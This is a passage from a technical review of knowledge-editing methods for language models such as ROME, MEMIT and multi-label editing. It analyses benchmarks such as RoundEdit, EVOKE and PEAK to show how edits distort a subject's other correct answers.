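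Hsueh and colleagues suggest that SERAC's classifier failed to adopt most of the edits, which would explain its low success rate and low D, but not its IR of 99.62%. If the questions had gone to the untouched base model, GPT-J, no probability would have changed and IR would be zero. More likely, SERAC's separate model did answer, and it gives all these names a lower probability than GPT-J does. The probability of nearly every answer would then fall, while the answers' shares stayed similar. In that case, the high IR reflects a switch between two models, and GPT-J itself is unchanged.

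### Over-strong targets in EVOKE

Competition matters most if editing methods raise the probability of their targets too much. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that they do. After an edit, the model gives the new object too high a probability even when it can't be the answer to the question, which they call editing overfit. They attribute this to the training objective shared by all the methods they tested, which maximises the probability of the new object after one kind of prompt.

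The EVOKE benchmark uses edits such as changing the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. One task asks questions that depend on the edited fact, such as which university the founder of Microsoft attended. "Steve Jobs" is not a possible answer. Before editing, GPT-J gave such impossible answers an average probability of 0.27%. This rose to 41.03% after a ROME edit and 25.80% after a MEMIT edit.

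Two further tasks measure how much an edit raises the new object's probability on related questions. One keeps the subject and changes the relation ("When was Microsoft founded?"), and the other keeps the relation and changes the subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). ROME raised the probability from 0.63% to 54.15% on questions about the same subject, but only from 0.31% to 2.51% on questions about other subjects, as one would expect from a method that attaches the new object to the subject's key. Fine-tuning raised it to 56.46% on questions about other subjects.

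The same-subject task also allows a rough estimate of how much competition can explain. If the edit's object took its probability from all other continuations in proportion, the probability of the correct answer should fall by the factor derived above. The last column below applies that factor to the GPT-J averages from Zhang and colleagues, who don't make this calculation.

| Model | Edit's object | Correct answer | Correct answer expected from competition alone |
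|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.63% | 6.95% | |
| After ROME | 54.15% | 1.80% | 3.21% |
| After MEMIT | 33.45% | 2.90% | 4.65% |
| After ROME with LTI | 10.18% | 3.52% | 6.28% |
| After MEMIT with LTI | 19.96% | 4.18% | 5.60% |

Their remedy, LTI (Learn the Inference), adds constraints during the edit so that the model uses the new fact much as an unedited model would use a fact stated in its prompt.

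Competition accounts for about 73% of the correct answer's fall after ROME and 57% after MEMIT. The rest of the lost probability went to continuations other than the edit's object. With LTI, ROME's object reaches only about 10%, yet the correct answer keeps only half its original probability, and competition explains only a fifth of the fall. So a weaker target helps, but the edit seems to disturb the subject's other facts in some further way. These estimates come from averages and could be fairly inaccurate if the correct answers started out most probable in the cases where the edit's object rose most.

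EVOKE isn't a round-edit test, because it edits in only one direction, to a false object, and doesn't score other correct answers to the edited question. Competition should be stronger in RoundEdit, because the other answers follow the same prompt that the edit was trained on. Zhang and colleagues also found four common remedies for overfitting ineffective: limiting the size of the weight change, editing in batches, spreading an edit over several layers, and adding training examples. Later papers on editing, including *REACT* (2025) and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), still use their benchmark.

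The damage to a subject's other facts looks smaller in some tests than in EVOKE. In the survey by Hsueh and colleagues, ROME scored 78.94% on GPT-J for keeping an edited subject's other attributes the same. In EVOKE's same-subject task, the correct answer was more probable than the edit's object in 80.35% of cases before the ROME edit and in 6.77% afterwards. These figures do not contradict each other, because the questions and scoring rules differ, but they give widely different estimates of how much an edit damages other facts about its subject.

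### Losses that competition cannot explain

Nobody knows exactly which facts a large model trained on web text had learned before an edit. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented facts. Their world has 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five names. Every fact is a sequence of three tokens for subject, relation and object. They built one version with links spread evenly at random, and another in which a few entities have many links, as in real data. The trained models, with 6, 12 or 24 layers, answered about 99% of the facts correctly.

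They then edited single facts with ROME and checked which others survived. At least 99% of facts that shared only a relation with the edited one kept their original answer. Among facts about the same subject, only 36% to 57% kept theirs in the world of evenly spread links, depending on the model's depth. In the world with heavily linked entities, 48% did in the 6-layer model, 25% in the 12-layer model and 17% in the 24-layer model.

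These are changes in the model's top answer, not just small shifts in probability, and most of them can't come from competition with the edit's object. In the 12-layer model trained on the more realistic world, the original object was still more probable than the edit's object for 82.25% of the same-subject facts, but only 24.82% kept their original answer. So for at least 57% of these facts, a third token had overtaken the original object, which wouldn't have happened if the edit had only raised the probability of its own object. Takahashi and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their figures support it, and it is consistent with the leftover losses in EVOKE.

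When an edit changed other facts about the same subject, those facts tended to have relations whose internal vectors resembled that of the edited relation. In the 6-layer model with evenly spread links, the average similarity was 0.59 for changed facts and 0.49 for unchanged ones. The other correct answers in a RoundEdit item have the same relation as the target, so they may be the most likely to change, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

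Takahashi and colleagues also found that editing a heavily linked entity did more damage. In the more realistic world, the rank correlation between an entity's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94. If ROME mostly harms facts about the edited subject, part of this correlation probably arises because a heavily linked subject has more facts that can be harmed.

Takahashi and colleagues use the term "knowledge distortion" in a different sense from Li and colleagues. They define it as how far the edit moves the model's internal vector for a fact, divided by how far it moves the vector for the subject. A high value means that a small change in the subject's vector produces a large change in the fact's vector. Facts that changed had higher values than facts that didn't, 1.64 against 1.42 in the 6-layer model with evenly spread links. This measure doesn't involve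 several correct answers to one question, so it can't confirm or refute the D scores in RoundEdit.

The experiment is good evidence that ROME can replace a subject's other answers outright. But it covers only one editing method, very small models and facts one token long, and each edit ends with a false object. A round edit ends with a true object the model already knew, which may need a smaller change. In the same experiments, edits that moved the subject's vector further generally did more damage, so returning to the original answer could do less damage.

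### The missing controls

Li and colleagues don't report a run that strengthens the target object without first editing in a false answer, so their scores can't separate the effect of the false edit from that of the final edit towards the target.

Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence of how much probability the false answer keeps after a round edit. What they call a coverage edit replaces o₁ with o₂ and then o₂ with o₃, for the same subject and relation. They measured how much of o₂'s probability the second edit removed. On GPT-J the average was 99.90% for fine-tuning, 94.25% for ROME, 88.91% for MEMIT and 82.41% for MEND. If round edits behave similarly, the false answer has little probability left at the end, so it can't be taking much from the correct answers. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL is an exception, since its second edit removed only 32.29%.

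Three additional tests would separate the possible causes.

| Test | Result that would point to lasting damage | Result that would point to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Write the target in directly, to the same final probability as after the round edit | The other answers fall less than after a round edit, so the false detour did harm of its own | They fall just as much, so writing in one correct answer is enough |
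| Change the same weights at random, by the same amount | IR and D are much lower than after a round edit | They are similar, so any disturbance of that size would do |
| Divide each other answer's probability by 1 minus the target's, before and after | The results are lower after the round edit | The results are unchanged, so the target only took a larger share |

The first test has to match the target's final probability, or it would be unfair to the round edit. Fine-tuning, for example, would stop at once on a fact that the model already gave with 97% confidence. The third test needs no further editing, since Li and colleagues must have had these probabilities to compute D. It has to cover the whole answer set, because if the results fall, the lost probability may have gone to another correct answer.

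A later experiment comes close to including the first control. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) edits 1,000 facts in three rounds, first to the correct answers, then to false ones, and then back to the correct ones. Comparing the model after round one with the model after round three would isolate the effect of the intervening false edit. The experiment's stated purpose is to test whether repeatedly edited models stay consistent and can still be edited. If it also measured the other correct answers after rounds one and three, it would answer the question that RoundEdit leaves open.

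### Later models

There appear to be no published RoundEdit scores for any model newer than GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). The 2024 survey added new methods but kept GPT-J. Jiang and colleagues ran re-edits on LLaMA2-7B as a baseline for undoing edits, but they scored agreement and divergence in the model's output and did not use IR or a set of other correct answers.

Work on newer models has mostly looked at broader damage. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind RoundEdit, cites knowledge distortion as a known pitfall. The researchers edited Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and other models, and tested general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Most methods did little harm to Llama2-7B with fewer than 20 edits in a row, but after 10,000 edits, models produced empty strings or random characters.

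Those results concern edits that accumulate, whereas a RoundEdit item involves two edits, and researchers usually restore the model after each test. The results still suggest that model size matters for at least one method. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, performance declined more slowly in larger models after ROME edits, but there was no such trend for MEMIT. The ROME scores from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may therefore overstate the effect of a round edit on a larger model.

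## Does editing in several correct answers at once undo the damage?

Editing in several correct answers at once removes most of the losses that a MEMIT round edit causes, but it doesn't return the model to its original state. Nearly all the other correct answers end up more probable than they were before any editing. On GPT-J, more of the edits also fail.

In their remedy, multi-label editing (MLE), Li and colleagues give MEMIT three correct objects for the same subject and relation as one batch. The objects come from the Wikidata triples in the RoundEdit dataset. For James J. Lovelace, the batch might contain the Army's staff college, Indiana University and the Naval War College. MEMIT can make many edits in one operation, although its designers excluded batches like this one as conflicting.

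The appendix describes a looser procedure, illustrated by an edit that moves Joe Biden's birthplace from California to Florida. Before editing, the researcher looks for concepts the model associates with the two states, such as America, and then writes in "Florida" and "America" together. The extra label comes from the model's own associations and is a nested answer, not a list answer like Lovelace's schools. The published scores are for the first procedure, which uses three objects from the dataset.

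### What the update does to the weights

MEMIT changes one layer's matrix by Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K holds the keys of the new facts, R holds their residuals and C represents the old keys. In a multi-label edit, all three facts have the same subject and the same prompt, so they share a single key k. Only the residuals r₁, r₂ and r₃ differ, one for each object. The two products in the formula become

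KKᵀ = 3kkᵀ and RKᵀ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)kᵀ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one term such as 3kkᵀ. Applying it, and multiplying Δ by k to get the shift in the layer's output for this subject, gives

Δk = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) · a/(1 + 3a), where a = kᵀC⁻¹k.

Li and colleagues don't include this derivation, but it needs only MEMIT's formula and the shared key. The number a is large when the old keys have only small components in the direction of k. As a grows, the fraction a/(1 + 3a) approaches one third, and the shift approaches the average of the three residuals. The same happens in every layer that MEMIT edits.

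Equivalently, Δk = r̄ · 3a/(1 + 3a), where r̄ is the average residual. Three edits with the same key therefore act like a single edit towards the average target value, with three times the weight. When a = 1, an ordinary MEMIT edit covers half the distance to its own target value, and the multi-label edit covers three-quarters of the distance to the average. Averaging preserves what the three residuals have in common but dilutes the parts specific to one answer, because each residual is scaled by a quarter instead of the half it would get in an edit of its own.

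This is why the update favours no single answer and may weaken each. To illustrate the size of the effect with the invented Biden probabilities used earlier, suppose that each value, written in alone, would raise its answer to 0.95 and affect other continuations only by taking probability from them. If the later layers respond proportionally and a is large, each answer gets a third of the boost it would get alone, measured on a logarithmic scale. D is multiplied by 100 here to match the scale that Li and colleagues appear to use.

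| | Original | "Pennsylvania" written in alone | All three written in together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Scranton | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| America | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.80 | 0.044 | 0.39 |
| IR | | 100% | 0% |
| D × 100 | | 20 | 0.2 |

The multi-label edit does far better on both measures, and no answer's probability gets close to 0.95. The edit also brings the three probabilities closer together, because an answer that starts with a lower probability needs a bigger boost to reach 0.95, and each answer receives a third of the boost it needs.

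The second half of a round edit is harder because the first half has just made a false answer very probable. If "Florida" starts at 0.95, it still has a probability above 0.80 after the averaged edit, under the same assumptions. Real residuals probably lower it further. Each of the three residuals has to make "Florida" less likely, and if they share a component that does this, averaging preserves it. Whether the false answer goes away would then depend on how much the residuals share.

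### Key collisions in other tests

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) found in *MEMIT-Merge* that MEMIT generally does poorly when a batch contains several edits about the same subject. They compared 100 invented facts about a single subject, John Smith, with the same relations and objects spread over 100 different subjects. When the subjects differed, MEMIT's success rate hardly changed with batch size. When all the facts were about John Smith, it dropped sharply at a batch size of two and fell below 50% by ten.

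With all 100 facts in one batch, MEMIT succeeded on 27% of the John Smith edits in GPT-J and 38% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with at least 99% when each fact had a different subject. Fine-tuning did about as well on one subject as on many. Dong and colleagues attribute MEMIT's failures to the shared key, since a matrix cannot give several outputs for the same input. They also tried keys that were similar but not identical, and more edits failed as the keys got closer.

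These batches also did almost no harm to unrelated facts. In GPT-J, MEMIT scored 1.00 for leaving such facts unchanged when John Smith was the subject of the edits, and 0.93 when the subjects were distinct. Dong and colleagues attribute the high score to the edits having so little effect. Low disturbance can therefore mean that an edit was weak, so it helps to check the success rate before treating a low distortion score as evidence of repair.

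The John Smith facts have different relations, such as his sport and his country, so a single value could in principle encode them all, with later layers extracting the part relevant to each question. In a multi-label edit, such as the one for Lovelace's schools, all the labels answer the same question and have to share a single probability distribution. If success meant being the model's most likely output, at most one of her three labels could succeed at a time.

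Dong and colleagues propose MEMIT-Merge as a remedy. It searches for one value that suits all the facts about a subject by minimising the sum of −log P over the facts' objects, so it settles the conflict during the search instead of averaging afterwards. With 100 facts about John Smith, it raised success from 27% to 51% in GPT-J and from 38% to 71% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

When a question has several answers, though, minimizing that sum pushes them toward equal probability. With three single-token answers, the sum is smallest when each has a probability of one third, whatever probabilities the model gave them before the edit. To restore the original proportions, an edit would have to weight each answer's term by its original share, which neither MEMIT-Merge nor multi-label editing does.

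### What multi-label editing does to the scores

Li and colleagues compared round edits by plain MEMIT with round edits that use MLE, on the same four measures as before.

| Model and split | Method | Success | D | IR | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Easy | MEMIT | 86.44 | 5.94 | 49.98 | 45.36 |
| | MEMIT with MLE | 83.62 | 3.05 | 4.66 | 1.72 |
| GPT-2 XL, Hard | MEMIT | 88.12 | 10.29 | 53.38 | 50.12 |
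| | MEMIT with MLE | 86.64 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| GPT-J, Easy | MEMIT | 99.52 | 6.44 | 56.91 | 53.52 |
| | MEMIT with MLE | 93.96 | 2.11 | 2.48 | 0.80 |
| GPT-J, Hard | MEMIT | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 | 70.44 |
| | MEMIT with MLE | 80.34 | 2.72 | 3.84 | 1.12 |

The fall in IR is enormous in every row. In the Hard split on GPT-J, plain MEMIT lowered the probability of 72% of the other correct answers, and the multi-label version lowered fewer than 4%. D fell by between 49% and 80%. (The two identical values of 2.67 for GPT-2 XL may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

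The gap between the splits also narrows. On GPT-J, plain MEMIT produced about twice as much distortion in the Hard split as in the Easy one, while with MLE the two values are 2.72 and 2.11. This fits the idea that the gap came from the final edit, which helped answers resembling the target and hurt the rest. When the edit includes several answers, their resemblance to one another matters less.

The drawback of editing in several correct answers at once is a lower success rate. It falls by at most three points on GPT-2 XL, but on GPT-J it falls by 5.6 points in the Easy split and 19.4 in the Hard split. Li and colleagues don't discuss this. In the final version of their paper, an edit counts as successful if the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.

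If the first half of the round edit was still an ordinary MEMIT edit, it must have succeeded almost every time on GPT-J, because plain MEMIT averages 99.72% over both halves. The second half would then have succeeded in only about 61% of Hard cases, since the average over both halves is 80.34%. In the other 39%, the false answer would still be more probable than the correct one. For the Easy split, the same calculation gives a second-half success rate of about 88%.

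That is an inference, because Li and colleagues report only the average and don't explain how they scored an edit with three new objects. If some of the failures were on the two extra labels, the edit may have worked better on the target itself. Still, the averaging formula does predict a weaker push towards each answer. Someone who wants to remove a false answer would care more about these failures than about a small loss for the Naval War College.

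### Why a low Ignore Rate isn't a restoration

Li and colleagues' IR scores suggest that MLE overshoots the original probabilities, although their paper says it can "restore similar behavior compared with the original model". If MLE returned the model to its original state with small random errors, the IR would be near 50%. An IR between 2% and 5% means that almost all of the other answers ended with higher probabilities than they began with. This is similar to the invented example above, where every correct answer gained at the expense of everything else.

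Whether this counts as damage depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues allow that the twice-edited model may be better than the original, and a model that gives more probability to correct answers is arguably better. But it still differs from the original, and IR can't measure by how much.

D is more informative on this point, because it measures how the correct answers' shares have changed. MLE lowers D to between 2 and 3, but values in that range can reflect large changes. If three answers start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a change to 70%, 18% and 12% gives a D of 2.1 on the same scale, and a change to equal shares gives only 1.7. Even the lowest D in the table, 2.11, is therefore compatible with the model losing all preference among the answers in a set like this one.

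The method may be designed to level the answers' probabilities. Li and colleagues write that editing the answers together ensures the model "doesn't favor a particular label". If the original model favoured one answer, removing that preference is a distortion by their own definition. Most models probably would have such a preference for a person with one famous prize and four obscure ones. Publishing each answer's probability before and after the edits would show how far this happens.

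### Training on the answers that the test scores

The three objects used in MLE come from the same answer sets that D and IR score, so MLE is given some of the test's answers in advance, while plain MEMIT is given only the target. An improvement on those answers shows only that MEMIT can raise the probability of words included in the edit. The edit's effect on correct answers it doesn't name would be more informative.

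Both examples that Li and colleagues print have five correct answers. IR leaves out the target, so it covers the other four. The edit trains the model on two of those four if the target is one of the three objects in the batch, and on three if it isn't. Li and colleagues don't say which is the case, and they don't report separate scores for trained and untrained answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the untrained answers gained probability too. It uses EditSet, a dataset that Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) built from Wikidata in *SetKE*, with only questions that have several correct answers. In its main subset of about 40,900 statements, 56% have exactly three objects, 23% have four and the rest have more. Suppose RoundEdit has a similar mix and every untrained answer loses probability. IR would then be about 20% if the batch always includes the target and about 7% if it never does.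 The published scores are between 2.48% and 4.66%, below both estimates.

One possible reason is that the averaging formula keeps whatever the three residuals share. For three of Lovelace's schools, this could include a general push towards military and academic institutions. Such a push would also help the schools left out of the batch, as would any shared component that removes the false answer. But RoundEdit's real mix of answer counts may be quite different. If most of its items had only two or three correct answers, the batch would cover nearly everything that IR scores, and the low scores would be no evidence about untrained answers.

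A held-out test would settle this. For each item with five answers, the researchers could write in three, score only the other two, and repeat with a different choice of three. They could also write in the target with two wrong answers of the same kind, such as schools that Lovelace never attended. If his real schools gained just as much from that, the benefit would come from making schools in general more likely, which doesn't require the edit to use anything the model knows about Lovelace.

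### When the full answer set is unknown

Naming every correct answer is easy in a benchmark built from a database, but someone using an editing method may know only the one fact that needs changing. Wikidata would help with Lovelace's schools, if its list is complete, but less with Biden's birthplace, for which it would normally record only Scranton.

The appendix suggests querying the model itself before the edit. This would find answers that no database lists, and it would focus on those the model has already learned and could lose. However, the model's associations include mistakes. If GPT-J wrongly linked Lovelace to another college, a multi-label edit based on its associations would reinforce the error. And if someone has already tampered with the model, as in the recovery cases that Li and colleagues mention, its list may be missing the answers that the edit needs to restore.

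Wei and colleagues take the need for a full list further by editing the whole set of answers. For example, the Roman Empire extended into both Europe and Asia. An ordinary edit to replace Europe with Africa specifies only those two continents, and it may also turn Asia into Africa. Wei and colleagues instead change the set {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}, which explicitly keeps Asia as an answer. Their method, SetKE, pairs each desired answer with one of the model's current predictions, choosing the pairing with the highest total probability. It then searches for a value that makes the desired answers likely while keeping the model's predictions for "{subject} is a" close to what they were. SetKE handles genuine updates better than MLE as Li and colleagues tested it, but it also needs someone to supply the complete new set.

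To show that existing methods need such a change, Wei and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on 500 ordinary CounterFact items and 500 that share elements with other items. ROME's success on the editing prompt fell from 99.60% for the first group to 74.32% for the second, and MEMIT's fell from 94.20% to 70.09%. They attribute the drop to edits overwriting one another's values. This evidence about questions with several answers is weaker than it looks, because by their count only 315 CounterFact items share both subject and relation with another item. At least 185 of the 500 must therefore overlap in some other way, most likely by having the same relation and object, as items about two French-speaking authors would.

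Researchers could also protect answers that nobody has listed. Before the edit, they would record the model's probabilities for all continuations of the prompt. They would then train the edited model to keep those probabilities in the same proportions, except for the answer that is supposed to change. This would preserve the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It would be pointless for a round edit, because anyone who still has the original model can reload it.

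MLE shows that an edit can write a distribution over several answers directly, and that naming more than one answer in the final edit avoids most of the loss from a MEMIT round edit. A change in the model's wording would explain this as easily as a change in the facts it stores. The edit may have strengthened what the model associates with Lovelace wherever his name comes up, or only made a few school names more likely after "was educated at". The two explanations predict different answers to questions such as which generals attended the Naval War College, but RoundEdit doesn't include questions of that kind.

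## Can an edit add an answer without weakening the others?

Many real updates add an answer and leave the old ones true, for example when a writer wins another prize. ROME and MEMIT usually add the new answer, but in the most detailed test they also made the model rank many of the old answers below false ones. A looser test only checks whether the model can still name one of the old answers, and MEMIT sometimes gets a perfect score on it. Whether these methods preserve the old answers therefore depends heavily on how a test defines preserving them.

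The standard editing datasets contain few items that could test this. Wei and colleagues counted items that share a subject and relation with another item but have a different object. They found none among 10,000 items from zsRE, a widely used question-answering set, and 28 among 9,218 from MQuAKE-CF, a set of multi-step questions.

### Can the model still name a sibling?

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish between modifying a fact and injecting one. A modification replaces an object. For a relation that allows several objects, an injection enlarges the answer set:

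(s, r, {o₁, …, oₙ}) → (s, r, {o₁, …, oₙ, o\*}).

The RippleEdits benchmark includes a criterion called Preservation, which requires a model to keep its existing answers when an edit adds a new one. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

The prompt excludes the new answer, as in "The award received by {subject} which is not {new award} is". The model then writes up to 20 tokens and passes if they include at least one of the old answers. A model that knew four of a person's siblings before the edit and lost three of them would therefore still pass.

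Cohen and colleagues score only edits that worked and queries that the unedited model answered correctly. This rule is fair but may leave very few Preservation queries. Before filtering, the benchmark has between 0.4 and 0.6 per edit, about 2% of all its queries. On these queries, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL scored 100% for recent facts, 20% for randomly chosen facts and 100% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models retain correct answers more easily for popular subjects, but differences this large could also come from scoring only a handful of queries.

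Later scores vary just as much. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, reports Preservation on 100 edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit and SUIT both scored 100%, and MEMIT scored 7.4%. But MEMIT also scored only 13.1% when the question used another name for the subject, so something had probably gone wrong with its edits in general. The scores in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) are hard to compare across methods because each method is scored only on the edits that worked, which range from 18 to 99 out of 100.

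The name of the measure can also mislead. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the released benchmark's label for Preservation, "Forgetfulness", although the score measures whether the model has retained its answers.

### PEAK: ranking true answers against false ones

*Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (Ma, Ling and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter test called PEAK (Perturbation Evaluation of Appending Knowledge). Each item has a question, its existing correct answers, some false answers and one answer to add. The PEAK-CF dataset has 1,962 items built from Wikidata, and the answer it adds is false. PEAK-T has 993 items from another database, YAGO, and adds real facts from after 2021, which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could not have seen in training. For example, it adds China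 to the countries that have hosted the Winter Olympics.

The false answers also come in two kinds. Those that Ma and colleagues call Hard are directly linked to the new answer in the database, while those they call Random are not. Both kinds have the same type as the new answer, so if the new answer is a person, the false ones are people too.

Before editing, Ma and colleagues removed correct answers whose probability was below a threshold. They then removed any false answer that was more probable than the least probable remaining correct answer. Every item therefore started with all its correct answers ranked above all its false ones.

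They call the property they test additivity and measure it in three steps.

1. Compare the rankings after the edit. The Ranking Forgetting Factor (RFF) is the share of existing correct answers that are now less probable than the most probable false answer. The Ranking Noise Factor (RNF) is the share of false answers that are now more probable than the least probable correct answer.

2. Compare the probabilities before and after. Correct Probability Change (CPC) is the correct answers' average probability after the edit divided by their average before it. False Probability Change (FPC) is the same ratio for the false answers.

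3. Combine the two into an Additive Forgetting Factor and an Additive Noising Factor:

AFF = 1 − (1 − RFF) · min{1, CPC}

ANF = 1 − (1 − RNF) · min{1, 1/FPC}

Both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Each answer counts toward the shares in the first step with weight σ(P) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴾ), where P is the answer's probability, so likelier answers matter more. The weighting has little effect, because σ(P) only ranges from 0.50 to 0.73 when P is a probability.

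AFF and ANF respond differently to the competition for probability that complicates the round-edit results. Suppose the new answer rises from almost zero to 0.75 and every other continuation loses the same fraction of its probability. CPC is then 0.25 and the ranking of those continuations hasn't changed, so AFF is 75%. ANF is zero, because no false answer has risen or overtaken a correct one. Something other than this competition must therefore explain a high ANF.

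Every item starts in perfect order, so any change to the ranking can only make it worse, and Ma and colleagues don't compare their edits with random weight changes of the same size. RFF is also very sensitive to a single false answer, reaching 100% if one ranks first. Items in PEAK-CF have an average of 12 related false answers. If an edit put 12 false answers and the correct ones into random order, about 12/13, or 92%, of the correct answers would fall below the top false one.

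### What happens to the existing answers

Ma and colleagues tested five editing methods (fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and KN, which changes selected neurons) on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on PEAK-CF, with related false answers. An edit counts as adding its answer if that answer becomes more probable than the least probable existing one. "All named" means the edit also received every existing correct answer as a target, and APP is the remedy Ma and colleagues propose. The table omits KN, which added fewer than half of the new answers.

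| Method | New answer added | AFF | ANF | AFF, all named | ANF, all named | AFF with APP | ANF with APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.27 | 74.51 | 60.62 | 74.35 | 61.83 | 68.44 | 49.62 |
| MEND | 95.22 | 35.39 | 33.51 | 33.92 | 32.03 | 32.55 | 29.73 |
| ROME | 99.69 | 93.05 | 82.47 | 50.27 | 64.91 | 43.11 | 20.14 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 94.26 | 84.14 | 48.10 | 66.72 | 38.83 | 17.41 |

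ROME and MEMIT added almost every new answer and did the most damage to the old ones. Related false answers also gained, with ANF scores above 80%, so competition with the new answer alone doesn't explain the damage. With unrelated false answers, ANF was lower but still above 50% for both methods. The scores on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 were almost the same.

The two kinds of false answer also allow an estimate of how many correct answers were overtaken, although Ma and colleagues don't make it. For ROME, 1 − AFF is 6.95% with related false answers and 16.20% with unrelated ones. The correct answers and prompts are the same in both cases, so CPC is too, and the difference must come from the ranking. Since 6.95 is only 43% of 16.20, at least 57% of the correct answers must have fallen below a related false answer. (This is a weighted share, in which items count for more if their correct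 answers kept more of their probability.)

MEND looks much better in the table, but its edits also affect unrelated questions. The new answer became more probable than the right one on more than half of these questions, and on about 90% of them for GPT-J on PEAK-T.

#### True additions do less damage

Most real updates resemble PEAK-T, where the results are less alarming. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's AFF with related false answers was 57.65% in PEAK-T, compared with 87.44% in PEAK-CF. Ma and colleagues suggest that false answers have weaker links to facts the model has never seen. The truth of the new answer may not be the only cause of the difference, because the datasets also differ in their relations and in the number of existing correct answers, which averages 7.8 per item in PEAK-T and 13.5 in PEAK-CF.

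| GPT-J on PEAK-T | AFF, related | ANF, related | AFF, unrelated | ANF, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.48 | 38.66 | 33.87 | 4.02 |
| MEMIT | 50.18 | 36.35 | 22.85 | 2.95 |

Unrelated false answers hardly gained here, so competition with the new answer could explain much of the AFF in the third column. However, one false answer that overtook several correct ones would also raise AFF a lot and ANF only a little.

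The scores for related false answers have a different problem, because some of these answers are true. In the Winter Olympics example that Ma and colleagues print, the related false answers include Japan and Russia. Japan hosted the Winter Games in 1972 and 1998, and Russia hosted them in 2014. An edit that made the model more likely to name Japan would count as adding noise. It isn't clear how common such errors are, but they are a risk when the list of correct answers comes from an incomplete database, and they are most likely among answers closely related to the new one.

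*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* avoids this risk by leaving out relations such as "has child", where an answer that differs from the recorded one may still be correct. This makes its error counts more reliable, but they can't show how an edit that adds a child affects the model's answers about the person's other children.

PEAK also adds only one answer to one relation at a time, while an update to someone's profile may change their job, employer and home together. Dong and colleagues call such updates highly realistic, and *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) defines a separate task for them, same-subject editing, in which one operation changes several relations of one subject. A full test of additions would have to cover both cases, since adding a new employer could weaken the model's answers about the person's former employers and their family.

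### Protecting the answers during the edit

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), adds three penalties to an editing method's usual loss Lₑ:

L = Lₑ + αL₁ + βL₂ + γL₃.

- L₁ applies whenever a correct answer isn't ahead of a false one by a margin of 2 in log-probability, which means about 7.4 times as probable. For a correct answer o and a false answer f it is max{0, 2 − log P′(o) + log P′(f)}, averaged over all pairs, where P′ is the probability during the edit.
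- L₂ applies when a correct answer falls below its original probability P. It is the average of max{0, log P(o) − log P′(o)}.
- L₃ applies when a false answer rises above its original probability. It is the average of max{0, log P′(f) − log P(f)}.

With ROME, these penalties are added to the search for the value vector v, and the formula that writes v into the weights stays the same. When Ma and colleagues removed one penalty at a time, removing L₁ did the most harm.

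APP cut AFF by more than half and ANF by more than three-quarters for ROME and MEMIT on LLaMA-2. The main drawback was that ROME's success in adding the new answer fell on reworded questions, from 97.74% to 94.24% on LLaMA-2 and from 94.05% to 87.17% on GPT-2 XL. APP made little difference to MEND, which used only L₁.

Much of this gain could come from telling the method what the existing answers are. The "all named" columns test this and are also relevant to multi-label editing. Naming all the existing answers roughly halved AFF for ROME and MEMIT but reduced ANF by only about a fifth. The correct answers recovered, but many related false answers stayed above the weakest correct one. RoundEdit's scores don't include false answers, so they couldn't have detected this after a multi-label edit.

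APP was trained on the same related false answers that the test scores, which inflates its results on them. It wasn't trained on the unrelated false answers, yet it still reduced ANF on those from 52.25% to 13.74% for ROME and from 53.61% to 11.69% for MEMIT. The correct answers can't be checked this way because APP is normally given all of them. Ma and colleagues varied how many correct and false answers APP received, and found that even a few helped and more helped further. They don't score the listed and unlisted answers separately, so it is unclear how well APP protects unlisted answers.

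APP also isn't designed to keep the original distribution. L₂ doesn't penalize a rise in a correct answer's probability, and L₁ can make the gap between correct and false answers wider than it was before the edit. This seems reasonable for adding an answer, but it means that a good AFF doesn't show that the old answers have kept their relative probabilities.

### How an unedited model gives several answers

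PEAK and RoundEdit both score probabilities after a single prompt. Knowing how a model goes from its first answer to its second helps us interpret those probabilities. Yan and Jia studied this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using prompts such as "List three cities from China" and requests for an artist's songs or an actor's films. They kept only cases where all three answers were correct and examined the model just before it produced each one.

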